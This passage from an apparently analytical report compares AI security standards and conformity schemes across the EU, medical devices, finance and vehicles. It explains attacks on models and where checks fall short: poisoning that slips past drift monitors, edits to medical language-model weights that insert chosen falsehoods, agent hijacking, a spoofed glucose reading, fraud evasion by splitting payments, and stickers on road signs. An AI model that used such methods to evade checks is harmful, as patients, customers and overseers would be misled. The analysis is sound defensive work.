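A test result applies to the version tested, and some models change every week. When ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008 in January, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for such systems. The specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes a largely automated alternative:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
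2. It sorts them into quality dimensions, which have to include cybersecurity and robustness, and identifies the risks under each.
3. For each requirement, it chooses something to measure, a threshold and how often to measure it.
4. Software takes the measurements from logs, model files and data samples, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's status.
5. If a measurement fails, the provider corrects the problem, and the next round shows whether the correction worked.

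An assessment also takes place whenever the provider deploys a new model. Other events, such as a detected security anomaly, can trigger one.

In this scheme, the provider sets the pass thresholds and must justify each one by the system's intended use and operating setting. ETSI expects stakeholders to review and approve the plan before the assessments begin. If the provider assesses itself, no outside auditor has to check the thresholds. If there is an outside auditor, it verifies or formally accepts the provider's criteria "where applicable". The auditor could reject a bad threshold, but it starts from the provider's number rather than one set by a standard.

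The specification gives the example of a company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets. One requirement is that no readable personal data appear in the assistant's answers or logs, measured by the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data. The engineering team sets the threshold at 0.5%, because zero is often impractical when scanners raise false alarms. The measured share is 0.3%, so the report rates the system "conformant" and cites the AI Act and the EU's data protection law.

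If the assistant handles 100,000 tickets a month, a 0.3% leak rate could mean 300 summaries containing personal data, when the requirement allows none. The scanner also finds only what it recognises. If it missed half of the leaks, the true rate would be 0.6% and the system should have failed. Three leaks in a sample of 1,000 outputs are also compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. ETSI requires providers to identify such sources of uncertainty but only recommends calculating their size, and the example report gives a single figure.

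The metric also measures accidental leaks in everyday use. If an attacker tricks the assistant into revealing one particular customer's address, that adds a single leak to the month's total, so the rate would barely change and the system would still conform.

ETSI's other example concerns a model that forecasts sales. It monitors data drift, the difference between recent data and the training data, using the Population Stability Index. For each category of data, with a share q in the training data and a share p in the recent data, the software calculates

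(p − q) × ln(p/q)

and adds up the results. If one of two products rises from 50% to 75% of sales, the index is about 0.27. This happens to be the value in ETSI's example, where the threshold is 0.20. The system loses its conforming status for the time being, and the company plans to retrain the model on recent data.

This is a sensible check on forecasts, but it does little against poisoning. If an attacker added 250 extra records for one of the two products to a million records, the index would be less than 0.000001. If someone had caused the large shift on purpose by placing thousands of fake orders, retraining on recent data would complete the attack. A company that uses drift as a security signal should find out where the new data came from before it retrains.

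Automated tests against adversarial inputs have a similar weakness. A program can run the same attack on every new version of the X-ray classifier, which helps catch an update that accidentally removes a defence. But people still have to design the adaptive attacks that have broken so many defences, and the provider has to add them to the automated tests.

The specification also has a more basic gap. Once a provider accepts a risk instead of reducing it, the risk is "not part of the assessment". The X-ray company could accept the risk of membership inference, never measure it and still report that its classifier conforms. A customer who reads only the status would not learn this. The full plan should reveal the omission, but only to a reader who checks for missing risks.

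ETSI also allows assessments to build on each other. The X-ray company's software could query the conformity status of the borrowed image model and include it in its own assessment. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as new measurements arrive. The provider is responsible for the integrity of the data it supplies, so the certificate is only as reliable as the provider's logs. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't require this method, but expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

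| Document | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Depends on the clause on acceptance criteria, which is not in the free preview |
| EN 304 223 | The developer, unless TS 104 216 adds limits |
| TR 103 910 | The organisation that uses it |
| TS 104 008 | The provider, with stakeholders' approval and in some cases an outside auditor's acceptance |

### The legal route in the EU

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but the article doesn't specify a test or a success rate. A company could try to prove compliance directly, but would then have to persuade the authorities that its interpretation is right.

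If a company's system meets a harmonised European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system does not meet the standard.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to prEN 18282 sets out which requirements of the Act the draft aims to cover. Conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope, so a company could pass every test in clause 11 and still break the law by leaving the server that hosts the model unprotected.

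No company can rely on prEN 18282 in this way yet. A catalogue copy from June 2026 marks the draft as not harmonised and gives 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date. The last recorded stage is the public enquiry that closed in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, but after a negative one the committee would have to revise the text and probably consult again. To save more time, the two bodies also moved several late drafts to a small group of experts to finish. Even a published standard creates no presumption of conformity until the European Commission has examined and cited it.

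The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. If CEN and CENELEC publish on their planned date, suppliers in the first group will have less than 11 months before their deadline, and the Commission's examination will use up some of that time.

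Most systems sold before these dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier might therefore rush an untested system to market, or later put off a security improvement because it would bring the system under the new rules.

### When a company may assess itself

Many high-risk systems never need an outside assessor. The route depends on the kind of system:

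| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems in the listed uses | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under existing EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws, often a notified body |

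A notified body is an independent organisation that a national government has approved to carry out conformity assessments. A provider that assesses itself must check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the EU AI Act's requirements and confirm that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for the authorities.

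A delay to prEN 18282 would affect these groups differently. A company that sells recruitment software can assess itself without the standard, but it would lack the presumption of conformity. A supplier of face recognition can assess itself only if it has applied standards or specifications for all the relevant requirements. If none exists for cybersecurity, the supplier and its competitors must all use a notified body.

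Critics of self-assessment can point out that the provider profits from a pass and usually chose the tests. Defenders answer that notified bodies are scarce and few people know how to attack a model well, so compulsory outside assessment could create long queues without producing good tests. That argument is plausible for low-cost checks of records and settings, but less convincing for adversarial testing, because the person who designed a defence is the one most likely to overlook the way around it. A provider that assesses itself can still hire outsiders to attack the model, as EN 304 223 recommends.

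The X-ray company may have less choice. EU law on medical devices already requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, so an outside organisation would examine the classifier. A general accreditation does not show whether that organisation has anyone who can design an adaptive attack.

### What each certificate proves

CEN-CENELEC distinguish several kinds of assessment, each with its own international standard for the organisations that carry it out. Three matter most here:

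| Assessment | Standard for the assessor | What the assessor examines | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system certification | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | How an organisation makes decisions, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes | The organisation had working procedures within the stated scope |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | A particular model or system, by a stated method | This version gave these results in these tests |
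| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | A product and often its production, against a set of requirements | The product met those requirements when the certifier decided |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organisation assesses risks, trains its staff and follows up on incidents. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between. ISO publishes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates.

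An auditor can award this certificate without anyone having attacked a model. The organisation assesses its own risks and selects its controls, and the auditor checks that it did so properly and follows its own rules. The certificate therefore doesn't measure how well any model resists an attack, but it is some evidence of security, because a company with good procedures is more likely to test its models and fix the problems it finds.

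In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That month, the US government published the study in which newly developed attacks hijacked agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of cases. The two results are compatible because the auditor examined how the company manages its AI, while the government's testers examined how one of its models behaved under attack. A customer who wanted to let an agent read untrusted e-mail needed the government's test results.

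A certified supplier may sell products that its certificate does not cover. The certification that Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models. It did not cover those models or the products that customers build with them. A hospital that buys an assistant from a certified supplier should check whether the certificate covers that assistant.

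A test report can show exactly how a model behaved under attack, but it becomes outdated as soon as the supplier retrains the model or someone publishes a better attack. ETSI says its continuous method complements management systems because it measures the AI system itself. A buyer has good reason to ask for both a management certificate and recent test results, and to read the test conditions.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate draft standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management duty.

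### Evidence of uptake

Surveys suggest that more organisations now check the security of AI tools before using them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026, 64% of respondents reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The Forum produced the report with the consultancy Accenture and surveyed about 800 people in 92 countries, many of them senior executives or heads of security.

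This is a large increase, but having a "process" is weaker than testing, since the process could be a form that asks the supplier whether its product is secure. The respondents reported on their own organisations, and executives who answer a survey on cybersecurity probably work for organisations that take it seriously. Accenture also sells security services. The survey suggests that awareness has grown, but it cannot show how many organisations had anyone try an attack.

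UK government research had produced less encouraging results in May 2024, when the government consulted on its Code of Practice. In that research, 47% of organisations using AI had no AI-specific security practices. This result and the Forum's do not show a trend, because their questions differed and the government had an interest in showing that its Code was needed.

There is much less evidence on EN 304 223 itself. National standards bodies had to adopt it by the end of September 2026, but adoption only means listing it in their catalogues. The chatbot builder, fraud-detection company and other organisations in ETSI's guide are illustrations rather than real cases. A useful case study would report which provisions a company found hard to meet, what meeting them cost and which attacks its testers could still carry out afterwards.

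A count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would measure how widely organisations have adopted certified AI management systems. A rise in that count could mean that models are better protected, or only that more customers are asking for the certificate.

No published study appears to link the use of any of this guidance to fewer successful attacks on AI models. That is unsurprising for a European Standard that is only a year old and a draft that nobody can yet claim to meet. Without such a study, the case for the guidance rests on evidence about individual defences and on the judgement of the experts who wrote it.

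Ordinary cybersecurity offers an example of such evidence and its limits. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls probably account for part of this difference, but organisations that seek a certificate may also be more careful in other ways, and comparing claims cannot separate the two effects.

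A similar study for AI would face further obstacles. Many victims never discover that someone extracted their training data or poisoned their model. Organisations that follow the guidance keep better logs, so they might report more attacks because they notice more of them. If 2% of organisations normally suffered a serious attack each year and the guidance halved that, the study would also need roughly 2,300 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year.

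Researchers could get an answer sooner by attacking AI systems directly. They could recruit organisations that follow EN 304 223 and similar ones that do not, and give the same red team equal time and access to each. If the team did not know which organisations followed the standard, its expectations could not influence the result. If attacks succeeded against, say, 60% of one group and 40% of the other, about 100 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

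## Use in health care and finance

Until researchers run such a study, hospitals and banks can rely partly on their own regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence on many medical devices before they go on sale. Bank supervisors mostly examine the bank itself, which chooses its own software. Device makers must therefore show more about each model than banks do, though not necessarily about how well it resists attack.

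### How a standard reaches a medical device

According to FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026), manufacturers can declare conformity with a standard on the agency's list to meet certain requirements for their devices. FDA may recognise all, part or none of a standard, and may later withdraw recognition. Recognition works somewhat like the EU's presumption of conformity, but FDA also recognises documents that are not full standards.

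AAMI CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), is a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US body that writes standards for medical devices. It covers only threats specific to machine learning, from data collection to maintenance. AAMI's AI committee chose a short "consensus report" because a standard would have taken longer and the threats were developing quickly (AAMI, 2026). The report appears as entry 13-153 in the Federal Register for 19 February 2026.

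The report CR515 describes 15 types of threat, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference and compromised software libraries, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. CR515 supplements AAMI SW96, a general process for managing security risks in devices. AAMI describes CR515 as guidance, so a declaration of conformity presumably shows that a manufacturer considered these threats, not that its device withstood them.

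Regulators outside the US also point manufacturers to standards. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, released a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* for AI-enabled devices. It highlights the main considerations at each stage of a device's life cycle and refers to international standards for more detail.

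### Risk management for devices that learn

ISO 14971 is the general risk management standard for medical devices. AAMI adapted it to machine learning in a 2022 consensus report, which an AAMI adviser quoted in TechNation describes as the first document on AI that FDA recognised. AAMI then turned the report into a technical information report, *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). In June 2026, ISO published a Technical Specification that builds on it, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026). CR515 could follow the same path from American consensus report to international document.

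The specification goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and explains what changes when a device learns from data, but it adds no new process. In the final draft, ISO (2026) advised manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, since test results could otherwise influence them. This is stricter than the ISO/IEC draft on statistical robustness tests, which lets developers set a threshold after measuring a baseline.

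*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the certification and consulting organisation NSF, especially praises a 15-row table of hazards. It lists data quality, bias and data storage among the table's subjects, but not attacks as such. Manufacturers should plan when to retrain a model, when to return to an earlier version, and how to track versions of the device, model and data. These plans also help a manufacturer recover from poisoning.

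NSF's main complaint is that the specification rarely defines acceptable limits for a problem or explains how to measure it. For example, it lists drift-detection thresholds as an issue but does not develop them. A manufacturer could cite the specification under every heading of its risk file and still not know what share of attacks succeed.

ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A manufacturer can use past records to estimate how often a sensor fails, but not how likely an attack is, because that probability can jump when someone publishes a working method. It is more useful to rate how much skill, access and equipment an attack takes, as Common Criteria evaluators do.

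### What FDA asks to see

FDA's main text on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft marked "Not for implementation". It was still a draft on 22 October 2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a medical-device security company. FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists for guidance. FDA also has final guidance on cybersecurity for devices in general, which Blue Goat Cyber dates to 3 February 2026. Section 524B of the US law on medical devices, which underlies both documents, imposes binding duties on makers of "cyber devices".

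The draft already seems to affect reviews. Since its publication and the recognition of CR515, Hogan Lovells has noticed "a dramatic increase" in FDA's security questions about AI, including questions about data poisoning and access to personal data. Some of the questions were about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm gives no count and advises companies that face such questions, so this is only its impression.

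The draft names seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen:

| FDA's term | What the attacker does | Closest term in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts false or altered data | Data poisoning |
| Model inversion or stealing | Infers details of a model or copies it | Confidentiality attack |
| Model evasion | Alters inputs to cause wrong classifications | Evasion attack |
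| Data leakage | Gets at training data or patients' inputs | Confidentiality attack or ordinary break-in |
| Overfitting | Makes a model fit its training data too closely | Usually data poisoning |
| Model bias | Introduces a bias or exploits an existing one | Poisoning or evasion |
| Performance drift | Shifts the input data gradually | Evasion, or poisoning if the model retrains |

The last three are types of damage rather than methods of attack, and they can also arise by accident. Listing them is still useful because a manufacturer that sees its device's performance drift should consider whether an attack caused it. FDA presents the seven as examples and does not include prompt injection.

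Under FDA guidance, a medical device manufacturer should add AI-specific threats to its threat model and risk assessment, and describe the controls that stop data from leaking. It should also explain why its security tests suit the model's risks. FDA expects at least fuzz testing, in which a program sends the device malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

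Neither test has to measure how often adversarial examples fool the model. Fuzz testing is especially weak at measuring this because its inputs are random or malformed rather than carefully chosen. But a manufacturer that lists evasion as a risk has to explain how its tests address it, so a reviewer could ask for a test using an adaptive attack, even though FDA's minimum tests don't include one.

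Other parts of the draft provide better evidence about poisoning. If the manufacturer started from a pre-trained model, FDA asks how it obtained the model and which dataset the model was first trained on. EN 304 223 requires an operator to justify choosing a poorly documented model, but FDA asks for the missing information itself. The X-ray company, which does not know exactly what data its borrowed model was trained on, would have to submit an incomplete file or find another model.

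The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they release. Such differences matter for security because retraining can remove a defence.

### One attack through a manufacturer's file

Researchers have attacked an AI app for monitoring blood glucose by exploiting a known flaw in its Bluetooth connection to the glucose meter. They inserted false readings while the app was running, without tampering with the model. A hypothetical example, in which a manufacturer makes a similar app, illustrates how a submission to FDA might address such an attack.

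The app receives a blood sugar reading every five minutes and warns the user when it predicts a dangerously low level. An attacker within radio range could keep sending readings of 100 milligrams per decilitre while the user's real level falls from 100 to 60 in 20 minutes. The app would give no warning, and the user could faint.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A stranger nearby replaces the meter's readings |
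| Risk assessment | Severe harm; requires cheap equipment, a known flaw and physical proximity |
| Controls | The meter signs every reading; the app rejects unsigned or implausible ones |
| Fuzz test | The app rejects negative values, missing times and garbled messages |
| Penetration test | Specialists with the attacker's equipment try to suppress a warning |
| Version history | The tested app and model are the ones on sale |

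The check for implausible readings would do little. If the app rejected any change of more than 3 units a minute, or 15 between readings, the attacker's readings would still pass because they never change. They would also pass the fuzz test, which checks for malformed messages, because each one has the right form.

Adversarial training would not help either, because even a perfectly robust model would give the same answer. A user whose level has stayed at 100 for 20 minutes probably isn't about to faint, so the answer is right for the data the model received.

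Only the signature works as a control, and only if it covers the time of each reading. Otherwise the attacker could record a signed reading of 100 and resend it repeatedly. A good penetration tester would try this, so FDA's minimum tests could find this device's most important weakness, which a test of the model alone would miss.

A careless or dishonest clinic may be entitled to send images, so a penetration test could find nothing wrong with the connection even if the clinic sends an altered X-ray. Only a test that attacks the classifier would reveal the problem. Testers have to choose tests based on the route an attacker would take, so the explanation FDA asks for matters more than the list of minimum tests.

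Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning about a device's security. The FDA publishes summaries of most of its decisions, but the security evidence belongs in a separate part of the submission, and manufacturers may leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summaries. A hospital that wants to know how a device performed under attack will usually have to ask the manufacturer.

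The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning (HIC-AIM)* (2023) gave US hospitals a list of nine concerns about AI in health care. The last two were attacks, with poisoning as one item and inversion, inference and model extraction grouped as the other. Most of the others were about matters such as accountability, transparency and the quality of source data.

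### Controls that do not fit the threat

The FDA suggests controls for several of the seven risks. Some fit well, such as hashes and anomaly detection against poisoning, and strict input checks against evasion. Others are harder to understand. For example, the FDA also suggests adversarial training against poisoning, but this mainly teaches a model to resist altered inputs, not to ignore false training data.

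The controls against forged data that causes overfitting or bias oddly include watermarking, which FDA itself describes as a way to prove ownership of a model. A watermark might help a company show that a competitor stole its model, but it would not reveal a forged patient record.

Secure multi-party computation allows several hospitals to train a model together without showing each other their data. Like secure aggregation, it makes poisoning harder to detect, so each hospital has to check its own data before training begins.

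Differential privacy is a more reasonable suggestion, because limiting how much one person's data can reveal also limits how much one forged record can change the result. But the protection weakens quickly as the number of forged records grows, as it does for a patient with many images. At ε = 1, there is hardly any limit on the effect of ten invented patients, who can make a given result up to about 22,000 times as likely.

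Differential privacy and adversarial training can both make a device less accurate. FDA asks manufacturers that use either to explain how they handled the trade-off. Suppose training with differential privacy lowers the share of sick patients a classifier finds from 95% to 93%. Among 10,000 sick patients, it would miss 200 more. A manufacturer might be able to justify this if the training data came from a study of people with HIV and the model were available online, but could hardly do so if only trusted staff could query the classifier and the data revealed little about anyone.

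A manufacturer that answers the question properly has to measure accuracy with and without the protection. FDA may therefore collect some of the best evidence on how much accuracy medical AI loses to privacy protection, but the public will see little of it if manufacturers treat the figures as confidential.

De-identification is another of FDA's controls against leakage. Removing names from training records helps if someone steals the database, but it does little against membership inference, because the attacker already has the person's record.

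### Poisoned medical language models

A single error in a language model's answer to a doctor, such as a wrong dose, can cause harm. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that changes 1.1% of a model's weights so that its answers contain falsehoods the attacker has chosen. The researchers tested it with 1,025 incorrect biomedical statements. The altered model repeated the errors but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

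This is model poisoning, which requires access to the model file but not to any training data, so cleaning the data or recording its source would not have stopped it. As with a backdoor, a malware scan or a general medical test would probably miss the change. A hash check would catch it only if the attacker altered the file after the publisher posted the hash.

A hospital could check the model's answers against a trusted source, such as a database of drug doses, as doctors ask their questions. This could catch a false fact without anyone knowing in advance which fact was false, while testing individual facts at random would probably miss it. However, the check works only for questions with a definite, recorded answer.

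There is little guidance for devices that use large language models or generative AI, which ISO excludes from ISO/TS 24971-2. NSF calls this boundary leaky because language models are also machine-learning models, and some products use them only to choose from a fixed set of answers. The manufacturer of such a product has to decide for itself whether the specification applies and defend the decision in its risk file.

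FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in devices on 18 August. The agency suggests a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers might also have to monitor their product's underlying general model, which another company may change. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

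Monitoring the underlying model would help protect against tampering after approval. The competency assessment would help less, because examiners can assume that a doctor who knows a subject well has not secretly learned one dangerous falsehood about it, but the attack on model weights shows that they cannot assume this of a language model.

### The financial sector's control catalogue

In finance, the closest equivalent is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, it adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to the rules and consumer protection duties of financial firms. NIST's framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any industry. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed the financial version with a council of financial trade groups and more than 100 financial institutions. TCS, an IT company,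 describes that version as voluntary and led by industry.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes the framework's core as a matrix of 230 control objectives, each linked to a statement of risk. The matrix comes with a user guide and a questionnaire. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, lists the framework's subjects as governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, outside suppliers and consumer protection. Security against attack is therefore one concern among many, as it is in NIST's original framework.

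A bank first fills in the questionnaire to find out how far it has adopted AI. The framework sorts its controls by stage of adoption so that firms can adjust their effort, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A small bank therefore doesn't have to work through 230 objectives to use one chatbot. But a bank that has adopted little AI can still be highly exposed to attack. For example, a small bank's only AI product might be a fraud detector from an outside supplier that it depends on for every card payment. The bank would need strong protection for that model even if the questionnaire placed the bank at an early stage.

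A voluntary framework can matter even if supervisors do not enforce it. According to Lowenstein Sandler, many of the controls specify a system behaviour, a responsible person and evidence that should stand up to an audit or a supervisor's review. The firm adds that US state regulators use such texts to learn what good practice is. A bank that ignores the framework may have to explain to an examiner what it does instead.

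Of two companion documents from the same programme, one covers labels that describe a dataset's quality, which could help a bank that buys training data. The other covers "AI enhanced fraud". Grant Thornton, a consultancy, says it includes staff education, awareness, incident response and reporting. Going by that description, it helps banks deal with criminals who use AI rather than protect their own fraud detectors.

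Banks may also get less from NIST's control overlays than they first expected. *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (Digital Health Insights, 2025) reports that the August 2025 concept paper gave credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI. NIST has since chosen two other examples, equipment failures and job applications. A bank can still adapt the job application overlay to credit underwriting, since both kinds of system judge people from tables of personal data. The article also notes that earlier NIST controls became de facto standards in finance and health care.

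### A fraud detector under attack

Fraud detection shows why a bank needs more than a record of its procedures. The fraud-detection company in ETSI's guide plans for poisoning, evasion and model theft, but the guide does not give an example of a test. The example below is invented.

In past data, a bank's detector stops 90% of fraudulent card payments, which average $800 each. Thieves cannot change a cardholder's history, but they control the amount, the shop and the time. A sensible test therefore lets the tester change only those three things.

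Suppose the tester splits each payment of 800 dollars into four payments of 200. The detector stops each smaller payment only 40% of the time, and the bank blocks the card as soon as it stops one. The thief has a 60% chance of getting the first payment, a 36% chance of getting the first two, about a 22% chance of getting the first three and about a 13% chance of getting all four. On average, the thief takes 261 dollars per card, compared with 80 dollars without the split.

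The bank's losses have more than tripled, but the detector still catches 87% of the thieves at some point, down from 90%. A report that gave only the share of thieves caught would not show the increase in losses. It would meet a control objective that required "evidence of testing", but not one that required the expected loss under attack.

Retraining the model on customers' complaints adds a poisoning risk, because a small theft that nobody notices enters the training data as a legitimate payment. Thieves can exploit this by making many tiny payments before a large one. The bank can reduce the risk by having investigators check a random sample of payments, including ones that nobody complained about.

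Explanations can also help attackers. When a bank refuses a payment, the customer may reasonably want to know why. If the bank answers that the amount was unusual for that shop, a thief learns what to change next time. The bank could withhold full reasons until the customer proves their identity, though a thief who has taken over the account may pass that check.

The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that entry. Suppliers of credit-scoring software will therefore have a legal reason to use prEN 18282 once it becomes a harmonised standard. For suppliers of fraud-detection systems, following the standard is voluntary, even though criminals attack those systems every day.

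### Evidence about the model or about the process

The health documents generally require more evidence about the product, and the financial framework more about the institution:

| Document | Status | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Accuracy in the intended patients; results of security tests suited to the model's risks | Threat model, risk assessment, version history |
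| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Published, guidance | Test results compared with criteria that the manufacturer sets | Risk plan, including when to retrain or go back a version |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Published, voluntary | System behaviour, where a control calls for it | Named owners and records for auditors and supervisors |

FDA's draft guidance is more detailed on testing accuracy than on testing resistance to attack. It suggests, for instance, that validating a device at three or more US clinical sites in different regions may be appropriate, and FDA wants separate results for groups of patients who might fare worse. For attacks, FDA does not specify how many attempts a tester should make, what level of attacker knowledge to assume or what success rate would be too high. Manufacturers therefore have to decide for themselves how to show that a device resists a skilled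 attacker.

Evidence after release is even weaker. The FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring performance under its 510(k) route, which is for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer that monitors anyway could notice an attack that changes many results but would probably miss one that targets a single patient.

Banks have an advantage here because many of them see the results of attacks as financial losses. If a fraud detector suddenly performs badly, the bank loses money within weeks and can estimate from its losses roughly how well thieves are doing. When an X-ray classifier misses a collapsed lung, there may be no sign that anyone tampered with the image. Process evidence is therefore more acceptable for a fraud detector than for an X-ray classifier, if the process includes measuring losses and acting on them.

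For some AI models, a bank's own losses are a poor sign of whether the model has been attacked. If someone uses a credit model to work out that a customer once defaulted on a loan, the customer is harmed and the bank may never find out. Poisoned training data could also make a model refuse loans to creditworthy people, who would seldom know why. A supervisor would need to see attack tests on these models.

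## Use in vehicles, aircraft and face recognition

An attacker can target a car's camera by putting a sticker on a road sign and leaving, whereas someone attacking a bank's fraud detector has to go through the payment system, where the bank can log every attempt. A digital signature, which protected the glucose monitor, does not help here because the camera's image is genuine and only the sign has changed. Cameras on aircraft and in face recognition are vulnerable in the same way, but only face recognition has an established laboratory test for such attacks.

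### Which standard covers an altered road sign

Carmakers work with several standards that divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but misjudge a situation. A table in that standard (ISO, 2022) assigns the shortcomings of AI algorithms and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, to ISO 21448, and attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. The scope of ISO 21448 also excludes "cybersecurity threats".

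ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the two safety standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors in a vehicle's AI or by outputs that are not good enough. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The manufacturer instead writes an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough.

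ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers deliberate attacks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer identifies what needs protection, how someone might compromise it and what damage would follow, then rates each risk by its impact and how easily an attacker could succeed. The standard does not prescribe any particular technology.

An altered sign fits the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 fairly well. An attack is a "set of deliberate actions", and a weakness can be any "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", which includes a model's sensitivity to stickers. The standard makes nobody responsible for protecting the sign, because it is not part of the vehicle, but the system that reads the sign is in scope.

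| Why the car misreads the sign | Standard that applies |
|---|---|
| The camera is faulty | ISO 26262 |
| Snow covers half the sign | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A football fan has put a club sticker on it | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, probably |
| An attacker has put on a sticker designed to fool the model | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack, ISO/PAS 8800 for the underlying weakness |

Both documents therefore apply to the last case, but this arrangement depends on intent, which a camera cannot detect, and on the safety and security teams talking to each other. The safety team might leave deliberately placed stickers to the security team, which mostly deals with software and networks and might treat a misread sign as a camera system problem. ISO/PAS 8800's table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that safety and security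 are more closely linked for AI than for other vehicle systems, because the AI is exposed to its environment and processes every input.

Safety measures can also help against attackers. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has annex headings on robust learning and on inputs unlike the training data. A model that copes with dirt and graffiti on road signs may also resist crude stickers, but not necessarily stickers optimised to fool it.

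Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose doing the safety and security analyses together, starting from the same description of the system. The safety analysis rates a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still regain control. The security analysis rates impact and feasibility. In one of their scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes a neural network treat the road as empty. They rate the impact as high because a crash is possible, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. Combining the analyses also shows that a car with no driver to take over has no fallback.

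The ratings are judgements rather than test results. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning as highly feasible because they think it is easy to insert images into the training data. That may be true of a dataset from the web, but hardly of images that a carmaker collects with its own test vehicles.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a draft companion to ISO/SAE 21434, may make that standard's demands more exact. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), the draft grades how thoroughly a manufacturer carries out its security work. It also introduces a "targeted attack feasibility", meaning how hard an attack should be once the controls are in place. This resembles a pass mark, but the drafters expected to put it in an informative annex, so manufacturers could ignore it. The draft prEN 18282 will not directly fill the gap either, because the EU's AI Act largely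 leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws.

### Stickers against four commercial cars

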